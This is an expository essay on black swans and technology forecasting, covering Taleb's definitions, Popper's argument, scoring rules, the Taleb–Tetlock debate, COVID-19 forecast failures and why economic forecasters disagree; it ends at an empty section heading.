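# Black swans and disagreement in technology forecasting

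## What a black swan is and how forecasts are scored

A black swan is an event that its observers did not expect, has a large effect, and looks explicable afterwards. Nassim Nicholas Taleb, an essayist and former derivatives trader, popularized the term in his 2007 book *The Black Swan*, and people now apply it to market crashes, wars, pandemics and inventions. Technology forecasting means estimating whether an invention will arrive, when, and how far it will spread. The two subjects are related because well-informed people have often misjudged important inventions, expecting some years too late and others years too soon, and have rarely agreed with each other.

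### Taleb's definition

Taleb (2007), in *Prologue to The Black Swan*, gives three criteria for a black swan. The event is an outlier, meaning that nothing in the past convincingly pointed to its possibility. It has an extreme impact. Afterwards, people come up with explanations that make it seem predictable. He summarizes the criteria as "rarity, extreme impact, and retrospective (though not prospective) predictability". His examples include the First World War, the collapse of the Soviet bloc, the stock market crash of 1987 and the spread of the internet.

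The last criterion causes most of the trouble in learning from past forecasts. In an earlier essay, *Learning to Expect the Unexpected*, Taleb (2004) attributed it to hindsight bias. People remember the past as a compressed story in which the event looks less random than it was. Memory is therefore a bad record of what people expected, and the only good record is a dated forecast written down before the outcome.

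The Roman poet Juvenal wrote of a bird "as rare as the black swan" at a time when Europeans knew only white ones, and the phrase was later used in English to mean something impossible. In 1697, Dutch sailors under Willem de Vlamingh saw black swans in Western Australia. Philosophers like the story because a single black swan refutes "all swans are white", however many white swans people have counted. In a second-edition note in *On the Plumage of Birds*, Taleb (2010) distinguishes this logical puzzle about exceptions from his own subject, which is how much of history a few extreme events account for.

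Nassim Taleb also counts the failure of a highly expected event to happen as a black swan, so a widely expected technology that never arrives can qualify. He adds that a black swan can be gradual. The computer changed society over decades, though people noticed little change from one day to the next.

### The turkey and the butcher

Taleb's best-known illustration is a turkey. A farmer feeds the bird every day for 1,000 days, and each feeding strengthens its belief that people feed turkeys. On day 1,001, just before Thanksgiving, the butcher kills it. Taleb takes the idea from Bertrand Russell, who used it to illustrate the problem of induction, which is how observed cases can justify a claim about unobserved ones.

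Suppose the turkey uses Laplace's rule of succession, a standard way to estimate a chance from an unbroken run. After *n* feedings in *n* days, the rule puts the chance of a feeding tomorrow at (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2), which is 92% after ten days and 99.9% after 1,000. The estimate rises with every feeding, so the turkey rates its danger lowest on the evening before its death, even though its calculation is correct.

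In Taleb's chapter *One Thousand and One Days, or How Not to Be a Sucker*, the turkey's slaughter surprises the turkey but not the butcher, because an event is a black swan only relative to what an observer knows. Similarly, the attacks of September 11, 2001 were a black swan for the victims but not for the people who planned them. Taleb calls the search for an "objective" black swan the most severe misreading of his idea. A person can therefore remove a black swan by learning more, or create one through false confidence. His example of false confidence is Long-Term Capital Management, a hedge fund with two Nobel-winning economists, which collapsed in 1998 after relying on models that made such a loss look nearly impossible.

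People developing a technology often foresee advances that surprise outsiders. A laboratory may expect a result next month that outsiders think is decades away. Whether an event is a black swan therefore depends on whose expectations are considered, and on what date.

### Grey swans

Most technological surprises are less complete than the turkey's, because somebody had described the development beforehand, though most people thought it unlikely or far off. "Grey swan" usually means a high-impact event like this, which people knew was possible but did not expect. Taleb defines the term similarly in the book's *Glossary*, as an extreme event that one can take into account to some degree, such as an earthquake, a blockbuster book or a market crash, but whose odds one cannot calculate precisely.

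Writers do not use these colours consistently. In *Black Swans and Financial Stability*, a US Federal Reserve staff working paper, Barth and Schreft (2025) found that different authors had called the COVID-19 pandemic a black swan, a grey swan and a white swan. Taleb himself called it white because he thought a great pandemic was certain to happen eventually. Barth and Schreft trace the inconsistency to a tension in the original definition. Calling an event rare requires having thought of it and having some idea of its frequency, which is impossible for an event nobody has conceived of. They therefore drop rarity and classify events by prior awareness. A white swan is an event whose odds people can estimate, a grey swan is a known possibility with unknown odds, and a black swan is an "unknown unknown". Once a black swan has happened, similar events become grey.

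That is tidier, but whether an event counts as a black swan still depends partly on who is judging, though Barth and Schreft say otherwise. They judge by common wisdom, so somebody has to choose the group whose wisdom counts. Their list of black swans includes the dropping of the atomic bomb, which was no surprise to the thousands of people who had spent years building it.

Forecasters can only assign a probability to an event that someone has thought of. A forecasting tournament can therefore ask about grey swans, because someone can write the question.

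### Popper's argument, and what it leaves open

The philosopher Karl Popper thought he could prove that much of the future cannot be predicted. He was arguing against historicism, his name for the belief that history follows laws that can be used to prophesy its next stages. Marxism was the main example. Naimisha Forest's *Can we predict the future course of history?* recounts that Popper at first held only that historicism was a poor method. In the 1957 preface to *The Poverty of Historicism*, he claimed to have refuted it "for strictly logical reasons".

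1. The growth of human knowledge strongly influences the course of history.
2. No rational or scientific method can predict the future growth of scientific knowledge.
3. So nobody can predict the future course of history.
4. So there can be no theoretical science of history that works as theoretical physics does.
5. So historicism aims at something impossible, and it collapses.

The whole argument depends on the second step. Popper's reason for it is that if people could predict today what they will discover tomorrow, they would already know it, and it would no longer be tomorrow's discovery. The University of Turku (2020) research blog on the future of science illustrates this with general relativity. To predict in 1901 that someone would formulate that theory, a person would have had to specify which theory, which would have required Einstein's field equations, and anyone who had those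 would already have had the theory. A later University of Turku post, *Unpredicatibility of the Future of Science. Against the Received Wisdom* (2023), says that there are surprisingly few explicit arguments against predicting science and that they seem to grow from this one insight.

Mises Wire's *Popper and the Course of History* objects that Popper's claim is true by definition. If "future knowledge" means what nobody knows yet, then nobody knows it yet, but this does not show that any such knowledge is coming. The objection is logically fair but makes little practical difference, since the same article grants that past discoveries were full of surprises and that future ones probably will be too. The article also mentions, but does not pursue, a more useful reply: at the start of the twentieth century, some people predicted television without knowing how to build a set.

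They could do so because describing what a device does requires much less knowledge than designing it. Similarly, in 1990 anyone could state Fermat's Last Theorem and bet on the year it would be proved without knowing the proof, which Andrew Wiles finished in 1994. The University of Turku's *Future of Science. How to Build and Assess Scenarios?* gives the example of backers of expensive fusion experiments, who cannot say whether fusion power will turn out to be commercially useful but can judge that the experiments have a good chance of answering the question.

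So Popper's argument rules out predicting the content of a discovery, but not estimating its date, provided that forecasters can describe the discovery well enough to recognise it when it comes. Not every discovery meets this condition. The philosopher Nicholas Rescher argues that future knowledge is in large part inscrutable today, apart from facts about the past, and some discoveries raise questions that nobody had thought to ask. Forecasters cannot date discoveries of that kind, but they can try to date the many inventions that people can name but cannot yet make.

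### Probabilities, medians and intervals

For such inventions, a useful forecast gives the probability of a precise event, such as "a 9% chance that this happens before the end of 2030". The event needs resolution criteria, which are written rules for deciding whether it has happened. Without them, two people can agree on every fact and still disagree about who was right.

Forecasters usually give a median and an interval when they predict a date or an amount. They think the outcome is equally likely to fall above or below the median. Someone with a median of 2035 and an 80% interval from 2029 to 2060 leaves a 10% chance that the invention comes before 2029 and another 10% that it comes after 2060 or never. If it comes in 2031, it falls inside the interval, but a journalist who quotes only the median will report that the forecast missed by four years.

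Confusingly, "median" can also mean the middle answer on a panel when the members' answers are put in order. This median can hide large differences between the answers. If five people give an event probabilities of 1%, 1%, 2%, 9% and 40%, the panel's median is 2% and its mean is 10.6%. The spread between their answers is called forecaster disagreement, while forecaster uncertainty is the spread of outcomes that any one of them considers possible. A panel can have a lot of one and very little of the other.

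### Why one surprise settles so little

If a forecaster gives an event a 2% chance and it happens, that does not by itself prove her wrong. Only a forecast of exactly 0% would be refuted. If she gives a 2% chance to each of fifty unrelated events, she should expect about one of them to occur, and the chance of at least one is 64%. A critic who then cites only the event that occurred and ignores the other forty-nine is using evidence selectively.

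A surprise is still evidence, though of a weaker kind. If a second forecaster had given the same event a 9% chance, the outcome was 4.5 times as likely under his forecast as under hers. Someone who had trusted the two equally should now lean towards him by 4.5 to 1, which is a sizeable shift but far from proof.

The better test is calibration, the match between stated probabilities and how often such events happen. When a well-calibrated forecaster gives events a 10% chance, about one in ten of them happens. Testing this requires many forecasts, especially for rare events, because it takes a lot of data to establish how often a rare event happens. Taleb (2008) estimates in *The Fourth Quadrant* that one needs about 3,000 days of data for an event that comes once in 1,000 days, and 15,000 or more for one that comes once in 5,000. Hardly anyone has made thousands of scored forecasts about technological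 breakthroughs, so there is very little evidence for claims that somebody is well calibrated on them at the 1% level.

Calibration is also not enough. If 20 out of 100 questions resolve "yes", a forecaster who answers 20% every time is perfectly calibrated but gives no information about which 20 they will be. Another forecaster gives 80% to 20 of the questions, 16 of which resolve "yes", and 5% to the other 80, 4 of which do. She is also perfectly calibrated, but her forecasts are far more useful, and a good scoring method has to give her a better score.

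### Two scores

The Brier score is the squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower is better. The forecaster who always said 20% averages 0.16, and the more discriminating one averages 0.07. Saying 50% to everything earns 0.25. (Some tournaments add up the gaps for "yes" and "no", which doubles every number, so scores from different sources need checking before anyone compares them.)

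The logarithmic score is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. Lower is again better. Under both rules, a forecaster does best on average by stating the probability she really believes.

The forecasts of 2% and 9% for the event that happened have Brier scores of (1 − 0.02)² = 0.960 and (1 − 0.09)² = 0.828. Their logarithmic scores are −ln 0.02 = 3.91 and −ln 0.09 = 2.41. The table adds two other forecasts and the scores if the event had not happened.

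| Forecast | Brier, event happens | Brier, it does not | Logarithmic, event happens | Logarithmic, it does not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.998 | 0.000001 | 6.91 | 0.001 |
| 2% | 0.960 | 0.0004 | 3.91 | 0.020 |
| 9% | 0.828 | 0.0081 | 2.41 | 0.094 |
| 50% | 0.250 | 0.250 | 0.69 | 0.69 |

By the Brier score, the forecasters who said 2% and 9% both did badly, and someone who said 0.1% would have done only slightly worse than the one who said 2%. The score depends on differences in percentage points, and 2% and 0.1% are less than two points apart. The logarithmic score depends on ratios, so going from 2% to 0.1%, a factor of twenty, adds about three units to the penalty.

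This can reverse the ranking of two forecasters. Imagine 100 questions about unlikely breakthroughs, of which exactly one comes true. Forecaster A gives each a probability of 0.01%, and forecaster B gives each 2.5%. A's probability was too low by a factor of 100, and B's was too high by a factor of only 2.5. A still wins narrowly on the Brier score, 1.000 to 1.013, but B wins easily on the logarithmic score, 6.20 to 9.22.

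Which score is better depends on what the forecasts are for. If no important decision depends on the difference between 0.01% and 2.5%, the Brier score does no harm. If the event would cost a billion dollars, A's forecast justifies spending up to $100,000 to prevent it, while B's justifies up to $25 million. In that case, a score that puts A ahead is a poor guide. The logarithmic score gives an infinite penalty for a single forecast of 0% on an event that happens, which outweighs the rest of the forecaster's record, however good. Neither score measures the size of the event, which matters most for fat-tailed quantities, those whose rare extreme values dominate the total.

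### Who makes the forecasts

Some technology forecasts come from surveys of experts, whom the organisers choose for their knowledge of the subject. These experts understand the obstacles best, but few have a record of scored forecasts.

Superforecasters are people with a record of unusually accurate forecasts. The Good Judgment Project, a team led by the psychologists Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers, competed in a US intelligence agency's forecasting tournament from 2011 to 2015 and gave the name to roughly the top 2% of its participants by accuracy. The questions were mainly geopolitical and mostly resolved within about a year, so the title is good evidence of skill at that kind of question. It doesn't establish whether the skill carries over to forecasting inventions ten years away.

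Forecasting platforms such as Metaculus collect probabilities from anyone who wants to post one and combine them. In prediction markets, people bet money by trading contracts. If a contract pays a dollar when an event happens and trades at nine cents, the traders are giving the event about a 9% chance.

Modellers start from data. They may simulate an industry, or they may use trend extrapolation, which means fitting a curve to past costs or performance and extending it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* explains that Popper accepted that trends exist and can be useful to watch, but warned that a trend is not a law, because it can change or reverse when the conditions behind it change. An astronomer can predict an eclipse because the solar system is isolated and repeats itself, but a modeller who extends the price curve of a new machine has to assume that whatever has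 been driving the price down will continue to do so.

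## Whether rare events can be forecast: Taleb and Tetlock

Trend extrapolation is least reliable for fat-tailed quantities, because the extreme values that determine their average may not have occurred yet. Nassim Taleb and Philip Tetlock have disagreed for years about whether skilled forecasters can do better. They wrote a paper together in 2013, but by 2020 Taleb was calling superforecasting a "masquerade", and Tetlock answered that Taleb had misunderstood its purpose. Much of their disagreement is about a property of fat tails that a short calculation can show.

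### The mean of a Pareto distribution

The Pareto distribution is the simplest model of a fat-tailed quantity. It has a minimum, *m*, and a tail exponent, *a*, and the chance that the quantity exceeds some value *x* is (*m*/*x*)^*a*. The smaller the exponent, the fatter the tail. When *a* is above 1, the mean is *a*/(*a* − 1) times the minimum. An exponent of 1.2 therefore gives a mean of 6 times the minimum, and an exponent of 1.1 gives 11 times, so a small error in the exponent nearly doubles the estimate. Most other features of the distribution barely change:

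| | Exponent 1.2 | Exponent 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Median, in multiples of the minimum | 1.78 | 1.88 |
| Chance of exceeding 10 times the minimum | 6.3% | 7.9% |
| Chance of exceeding 100 times the minimum | 0.40% | 0.63% |
| Mean, in multiples of the minimum | 6 | 11 |

Two forecasters with these two views would agree closely about the typical case and the odds of a fairly large one, but would disagree by almost a factor of two about the average. Data would rarely show which of them was right. With *n* observations, the standard error of an estimated exponent *a* is about *a*/√*n*. For 72 observations and an exponent of 1.1, it is 0.13, more than the gap between the exponents in the two columns.

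Taleb and the statistician Pasquale Cirillo built a data set of 72 historical epidemics. *On Single Point Forecasts for Fat-Tailed Variables* (Taleb, Bar-Yam and Cirillo, 2020) puts the exponent for epidemic deaths below 1, where the formula no longer applies and the mean is infinite. Real death tolls can't exceed the world's population, so the true mean is finite, but it depends heavily on the largest toll the modeller allows. Even a finite mean can be impractical to estimate. Taleb and colleagues calculate that with an exponent of about 1.13, an average needs 10^14 observations to be as reliable as the average of 30 observations from a normal distribution. As a rule of thumb, they treat anything with an exponent of 2.5 or less as unforecastable.

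### Being right about the event and wrong about its size

*On the Difference between Binary Prediction and True Exposure* (Taleb and Tetlock, 2013) separates yes-or-no forecasts, which it calls "binaries", from exposures whose outcome can take many values, which it calls "vanilla", a word from options trading. For example, whether a company will make a profit is a yes-or-no question, but the profit could be one dollar or ten billion. Black swans and model errors do little harm to binary forecasts and a great deal to vanilla ones. Taleb and Tetlock warn that people often answer the easier yes-or-no question and believe they have dealt with the exposure.

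Their historical example, reprinted in Hedge Fund Alpha's *Difference between Binary Prediction and True Exposure*, is the First World War. A few observers in the early twentieth century foresaw a war among Europe's great powers. Almost nobody foresaw that it would kill twenty million people and help bring about a second war that killed sixty million more. Those few observers would have earned an excellent score on a tournament question about whether war would break out.

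Conversely, a person can profit by betting against the more likely outcome. CAIA, an association for investment analysts, retells Taleb's story of a trader who tells his manager that the market will probably rise, although he has bet on a fall. Suppose that each day the market has an 80% chance of rising by 1% and a 20% chance of falling by 10%. The average daily change is 0.8% − 2.0% = −1.2%. Someone who always forecasts a rise would be right 80% of the time but would go broke if he invested on those forecasts.

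A later paper, Taleb, Richman and colleagues (2023), in *The Probability Conflation*, puts the same point as a formula. Take a loss *X* and a threshold *K*. The part of the average loss that comes from events above *K* is

*K* × P(*X* > *K*) + ∫ P(*X* > *x*) d*x*, with the integral running from *K* to infinity.

A yes-or-no forecast is enough to compute the first term, which is the chance of passing the threshold times the loss at the threshold. The integral accounts for how far the loss may exceed the threshold. For a normal distribution with the threshold three standard deviations above the mean, the integral adds about 9% to the first term. For a Pareto distribution, it equals the first term divided by (*a* − 1), so it is five times the first term when the exponent *a* is 1.2 and ten times when *a* is 1.1. At these exponents, multiplying the probability by the threshold loss leaves out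 most of the risk.

Some forecasting questions are only about which outcome occurs, not how large its effects are. In *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails*, Taleb (2020) gives as examples who wins an election and whether a single patient survives for a stated time. He does not include the economic effect of the election, or anything in epidemiology, in this category.

### What the Good Judgment Project tested

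Tetlock's early work made him well known as a critic of experts. In a study he published in 2005, he collected about 29,000 predictions from 284 specialists and found that they had trouble beating simple statistical models. Taleb praised the study in *The Black Swan*. The Good Judgment Project then looked for people who could forecast better.

IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services, set the questions, and five university-based groups competed to give the most accurate probabilities. Mellers, Ungar and colleagues (2014) describe the first two years in *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament*. They began with 2,246 volunteers and randomly assigned them to different conditions. Some received about 45 minutes of training, including how to start from a reference class and average several estimates. Some worked alone and others in teams. After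 the first year, the researchers put the 60 best performers, called superforecasters, into five teams of their own.

The results cover 199 questions. A typical one asked whether Silvio Berlusconi would leave office as Italy's prime minister before January 1, 2012. Most had two possible answers, and the rest offered a few options or attached a condition. The questions stayed open for 2 to 418 days, with an average of 102, and forecasters could revise their answers until a question closed.

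Mellers and colleagues use the doubled Brier score, on which always forecasting 50% gives a score of 0.50. The average scores below are from the second year, for questions that stayed open for at least a month.

| Group | First week | Middle two weeks | Last week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone, untrained | 0.46 | 0.39 | 0.26 |
| Alone, trained | 0.42 | 0.36 | 0.24 |
| In teams, trained | 0.40 | 0.28 | 0.16 |
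| Superforecasters | 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.07 |

In the first week of a question, untrained people working alone did little better than someone who always said 50%. The superforecasters were as accurate in the first week as the untrained were in the last, a lead of about three months on an average question. They also did not fall back towards the average in their second year, as they would have if they had merely been lucky.

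The project also combined its members' forecasts by algorithm. *Forecasting Tournaments* (Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues, 2014) reports that the best of these algorithms was on the right side of 50% in 86.2% of daily forecasts and beat the other research teams by 40%. The 86.2% includes the days just before a question closed, when the answer was often fairly plain, so the margin over rivals who faced the same questions is better evidence.

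Mellers, Stone and colleagues (2015), in *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis*, examined more than 150,000 geopolitical forecasts by 743 participants and found that the same people tended to do well over time. They cite Taleb's *The Black Swan* for the sceptical view that success in such forecasting is luck. Their results contradict that view for questions a few months ahead.

None of this involved rare events. IARPA's question writers chose events they thought had a 10% to 90% chance of happening, so that the questions would separate good forecasters from bad ones.

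### The argument over COVID-19 forecasts

The dispute resumed during the pandemic, at first without Tetlock, when the *International Journal of Forecasting* set up a debate between Taleb and John Ioannidis, an epidemiologist at Stanford. The International Institute of Forecasters' *Learning from the positions of Nassim N. Taleb and John P. Ioannidis* (2020) introduces it as a disagreement between two people who both thought forecasting had failed.

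Ioannidis, Cripps and Tanner (2020) listed failed forecasts in *Forecasting for COVID-19 has failed*. Officials in New York expected to need up to 140,000 hospital beds, but on April 10 the state had 18,569 people in hospital with the virus. One model's estimate for Tennessee dropped from 15,500 beds to 1,232 within days. Another model predicted over 23,000 deaths within a month of Georgia's reopening, but 896 people died. Ioannidis and his colleagues blamed bad early data, models in which everybody mixes equally with everybody else, groupthink, and formulas with exponents, which magnify small errors.

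Some of these comparisons are unfair to the forecasters. A forecast of disaster can make people stay at home and so prevent the disaster. That can't explain Tennessee, where the estimate fell by more than 90% before behaviour had time to change much. It is also unfair to quote only the top of a forecast's range. The statistician Andrew Gelman (2020), in *(Some) forecasting for COVID-19 has failed*, pointed out that a political columnist had treated the epidemiologist Neil Ferguson's upper bounds as predictions. Gelman also noted that Ioannidis himself had estimated in April that fewer than 40,000 Americans would die that season. By the end of June the count was about 122,700.

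Later and larger evaluations mostly support the complaint. *Accuracy of US CDC COVID-19 forecasting models* compared models published by the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention against a baseline that assumed no change in case numbers, and about two-thirds of the models failed to beat it. *Challenges of COVID-19 Case Forecasting in the US, 2020–2021* covers 9.7 million forecasts for one to four weeks ahead. These forecasts were worst while the winter 2020, Delta and Omicron waves were growing, which is when people most needed them. In those periods, fewer than half of the outcomes fell inside the forecasters' 95% intervals.

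Ioannidis wanted better data and better models. Taleb and colleagues thought the whole exercise was mistaken. They said the forecasters would have been wrong even if their numbers had come true, because a single number cannot describe a fat-tailed quantity, and epidemics produce such quantities through growth. If cases multiply by e^*r* over some period, and the uncertain growth *r* follows an exponential distribution with rate *λ*, then the chance that the multiple exceeds *x* is *x*^(−*λ*), which is a Pareto distribution with exponent *λ*. Modest uncertainty about growth therefore becomes extreme uncertainty about the total. They concluded that governments should plan for the extremes, as the Dutch do when they build dykes, and act early while action is cheap.

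Ioannidis and his co-authors had two good replies. One was about the data, which cover only 72 epidemics that happened to be recorded. They pointed out that the first one from sub-Saharan Africa dates from 1920. Taleb and colleagues answered that they had studied only epidemics with more than 1,000 deaths, and that random samples of 30 from the 72 gave similar exponents. But random samples from a biased list are biased too. If historians missed many epidemics of a few thousand deaths and few of the largest, the estimated exponent is too low.

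In their other reply, Ioannidis and colleagues questioned what planning for the worst means, since there is always a worse but less likely case. They asked whether to prepare for an event with a 0.1% chance or one with a 0.001% chance, and how much to sacrifice to do so. Even the Dutch had to choose a limit, and they build for a flood expected once in 10,000 years. Ioannidis and colleagues also argued that insurance is prudent only if it costs less than the house. They did accept extreme precaution in the first weeks of an outbreak, when nobody knows how deadly the disease is.

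### Tetlock's reply and Taleb's answer

Taleb made his "masquerade" remark in that 2020 paper, which accused the superforecasting project of using tournaments to estimate the tails of distributions. In *False Dichotomy Alert*, Tetlock, Lu and Mellers (2022) replied that the project was meant to improve analysts' answers to questions that would soon resolve, and had never aimed to estimate tails.

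They then argued that the two programmes complement each other. Anyone who runs an alarm has to trade missed disasters against false alarms. In their illustration, based on rough values from the tournament, an alarm that catches 84% of real events also goes off for 67% of non-events when ordinary forecasters supply the probabilities, and for 50% when superforecasters do. Better forecasters ease the trade-off, but policymakers still have to decide how many false alarms to accept. Taleb's advice, on this reading, is to accept many when the danger threatens a whole society.

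Tetlock and colleagues also argue that Taleb's side has to judge probabilities itself. It concedes that some warnings of catastrophe are frivolous, and rejecting those requires judging how likely the catastrophe is, with or without a number. Otherwise anyone with a frightening enough story could stop any technology, such as genetically modified crops or the Large Hadron Collider. They ask what a prudent president would have done in the autumn of 2019 if intelligence briefings had raised his estimate of the probability of a pandemic from 1% to 10%.

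Taleb and colleagues denied that the 2013 paper had called the two approaches complementary, and said Taleb had declined to take part in IARPA's forecasting exercise because the two differed. They asked whether refining the estimated chance of a conflict in the South China Sea from 15% to 17% would change any decision. They also asked why people who forecast so well were not rich, and Tetlock's side had earlier challenged Taleb to publish the returns of his hedging strategies, but neither taunt has much to do with the mathematics.

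Their central claim, that skill at forecasting the probability of an extreme event "provides no information" on its expected cost, is too strong. The expected cost is the probability of passing the threshold times the average cost once past it. If the probability rises from 1% to 10% and the average cost stays the same, the expected cost rises tenfold. But Taleb has shown that the average cost can be enormous and unstable, and can even move in the opposite direction from the probability. A good probability estimate is therefore necessary for estimating the expected cost, but far from sufficient.

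A tournament could try to estimate the second number by asking about several thresholds. In a Pareto distribution, the chances of exceeding 10 and 100 times the minimum determine the exponent. But the table of exponents shows that forecasters would have to tell a probability of 0.40% from one of 0.63%. Checking who was right would take nearly 4,000 independent events.

Tetlock and his colleagues concede much of this. They say there are sound statistical reasons to expect the benefit of their methods to fall towards zero as events become rarer, though nobody knows how quickly. They also accept that forecasts of extreme losses need full probability distributions and scoring rules such as the logarithmic score. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, go further and call tournaments "misaligned" with producing useful forecasts of existential risk, because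 feedback comes so slowly. Taleb's side accepts that yes-or-no outcomes can be forecast and that the Brier score suits them. Both sides want more planning for catastrophes. They still disagree about whether a better probability estimate is worth having when the size of the event is unknown, and Tetlock has the better case on that question.

### Dragon kings

In Taleb's account, the largest events come from the same process as the small ones and give no special warning. Didier Sornette, a physicist then at ETH Zurich, disputed this in *Dragon-Kings, Black Swans and the Prediction of Crises* (2009). He argued that some extremes are too big even for the fat-tailed curve that fits everything else. Paris, for example, is larger than the sizes of other French cities would suggest. He called such outliers dragon kings because a king is far richer than his subjects and a dragon belongs to no ordinary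 species.

Sornette thinks that a separate mechanism produces these events, usually feedback that builds up over time, and that observers can sometimes detect the build-up. A material under strain gives off tiny cracking sounds at an increasing rate before it breaks. He looks for a similar pattern in markets, where a price cannot keep growing at an ever faster rate.

The laboratory evidence is more convincing. In 2013 Hugo Cavalcante, Sornette and colleagues built a pair of coupled chaotic circuits that occasionally produced a huge burst. They could predict the bursts and prevent them with small nudges. But they knew the circuits' equations and could observe as many bursts as they liked. Markets have had only a handful of crashes and have no agreed equations, and a bubble may also deflate slowly. Sornette's argument shows that extreme events can be predictable, but an analyst still has to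 find out whether each system has a warning sign and how often that sign is false.

### When a technology arrives and how much it matters

Whether an invention will exist by a given year is a yes-or-no question, however important the invention proves to be. The Good Judgment Project gives some reason to hope that people can forecast such questions with skill, although its questions ran for months, not decades. Arrival dates also have a long tail, because any chance that the invention never comes makes the average waiting time infinite. The median usually stays finite, so forecasters have good reason to state medians.

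The consequences of an invention are open-ended. Suppose two people both give a new machine a 30% chance of working by 2040, and both describe its economic value with a Pareto distribution, the first with an exponent of 1.2 and the second with 1.1. Their forecasts of the date will get the same score whatever happens, but the second person should be willing to spend almost twice as much on the project. In 2020, people could forecast when a COVID-19 vaccine would be approved, but the number of lives it would save depended on how many people the disease would otherwise have killed.

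## Why economic forecasters disagree

Professional economists forecast the same official figures month after month, from almost entirely public data, and still disagree. Some may be using older information than others. They may also start from different beliefs about how the economy normally behaves, or use different models of it. Researchers can separate some of these causes using forecaster surveys that go back to 1946.

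### Out-of-date information

Gregory Mankiw, Ricardo Reis and Justin Wolfers (2003) compared about fifty years of inflation forecasts by American households and economists in *Disagreement about Inflation Expectations*. At the end of 2002, the middle half of the economists expected inflation between 1.5% and 2.5% over the next year, while the middle half of the households expected between 0% and 5%. Disagreement grew when inflation was high or changing quickly.

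Mankiw and his co-authors explain the disagreement with "sticky information". Following the economy takes effort, so people update their views only occasionally and rely on old information in between. If one person in twelve, chosen at random, updates each month, 35% of people are using information more than a year old. When inflation changes quickly, these people still expect the old rate while others expect the new one. A model in which people update roughly once a year reproduced much of the rise and fall in disagreement, including in the early 1980s, when the Federal Reserve brought inflation down sharply.

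This explanation is more plausible for households than for people who follow the economy for a living. It implies that a forecaster with old information will expect too much inflation after inflation falls and too little after it rises. It does not explain why a forecaster would be optimistic year after year.

### Different beliefs about the long run

In *Why do forecasters disagree*, Patton and Timmermann (2010) used Consensus Economics' monthly survey of professional forecasters at banks, companies and research firms. An average of 26 responded. They forecast US growth and inflation for each year from 1991 to 2008, making 24 forecasts for each year, starting two years before it ended. Binder, McElroy and Sheng point out in *Term Structure of Uncertainty* that most research on the subject looks at only one forecast horizon. Patton and Timmermann compared many because different causes of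 disagreement should matter at different horizons.

Suppose growth tends to return to a long-run average, with 95% of any gap remaining after each month. If two forecasters agree about the average but differ by one percentage point about growth today, their forecasts will differ by 0.95 points for next month but only 0.29 points for two years ahead. If they instead agree about today but differ by one point about the average, their forecasts will differ by 0.05 points for next month and 0.71 points for two years ahead. So differences in information should matter most in short-range forecasts, and differences in prior beliefs or models in long-range ones.

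The average spread between the forecasts, in percentage points, was as follows:

| Months before the end of the year | Growth | Inflation |
|---|---|---|
| 24 | 0.42 | 0.44 |
| 18 | 0.37 | 0.41 |
| 12 | 0.38 | 0.32 |
| 6 | 0.20 | 0.18 |
| 1 | 0.07 | 0.08 |

The spread in the last row is small partly because most of the year's figures are already out by then. The top rows are better evidence. Forecasters disagreed most about growth two years away, even though current information is little help in predicting it.

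Forecasters also tended to stay more or less optimistic than their peers from year to year. Patton and Timmermann sorted them into thirds each year, from most to least optimistic. If position were a matter of luck, about 33% of the top third would stay there the next year. For growth forecasts less than a year ahead, 63% did, and 45% of the most pessimistic third stayed at the bottom. For longer-range forecasts, the figures were always above 50%. The spread among forecasters who had filed many reports was almost the same as among those who had filed few, so experience did not bring agreement.

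Patton and Timmermann conclude that differences in priors or models matter more than differences in information. They treat priors and models as one cause, so their results do not show how much each contributes. At horizons under six months, however, forecasters disagreed more about inflation than the study's model of economic uncertainty predicts.

Disagreement about growth was larger in weak years, and Patton and Timmermann suggest that forecasters rely more on their prior beliefs in a recession. *Disagreement Among Forecasters in G7 Countries* (Dovern, Fritsche and Slacalek, 2009) found a similar pattern, with disagreement about growth, consumption, investment and unemployment rising by about 40% in recessions. Disagreement about inflation and interest rates was considerably lower in countries with independent central banks. This fits the view that long-run beliefs matter, because a credible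 central bank gives forecasters the same long-run inflation rate to start from.

Incentives may explain part of the persistence. A firm that sells forecasts gets much more attention for being right when others are wrong than for repeating the consensus. *Rational Bias in Macroeconomic Forecasts* (Laster, Bennett and Geoum, 1999) found that American forecasters who gained most from publicity strayed furthest from the consensus. In Patton and Timmermann's data, a forecaster who predicts slow growth to keep a reputation as the market's pessimist would look the same as one who sincerely expects it.

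### Aumann's theorem

Under some conditions, experts cannot rationally go on disagreeing. In *Agreeing to Disagree* (1976), the mathematician Robert Aumann proved that if two people have the same prior, and their current probabilities for an event are common knowledge, those probabilities must be equal.

The theorem has three assumptions:

- **Common prior.** Before receiving any private information, both people would have given every event the same probability.
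- **Common knowledge.** Each knows the other's current probability, knows that the other knows hers, and so on without end.
- **Rationality.** Both update by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability when evidence arrives, and each takes it as given that the other does too.

For example, two forecasters, Anna and Ben, both start with a 20% probability of a recession, or odds of 1 to 4. Each then privately checks a different indicator. Each indicator reads "bad" 80% of the time if a recession is coming and 20% of the time if not, so a bad reading multiplies the odds by four and a good one divides them by four. Anna gets a bad reading and moves to odds of 1 to 1, or 50%. Ben gets a good reading and moves to 1 to 16, or about 6%.

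They then tell each other their probabilities, but not their readings. Ben can work out that Anna would say 50% only after a bad reading, and Anna can work out that Ben's reading was good. Each treats the other's opinion as evidence, and because the two readings cancel out, both return to 20% instead of splitting the difference at 28%.

The result depends on Anna and Ben sharing a prior. If Ben had started at 50% instead, the same exchange would leave Anna at 20% and Ben at 50%, and neither would have reason to revise further. Patton and Timmermann's forecasters seem to be in this position.

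Real forecasters don't meet the other conditions either. A published growth forecast of 2.1% is one number from a distribution, and incentives may have shifted it, so a rival cannot infer the evidence behind it the way Ben did. Mankiw and his co-authors also found that people reacted too little to recent economic news and made errors in the same direction several times in a row, which a Bayesian with up-to-date information would not do.

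### Cowen and Hanson's objection

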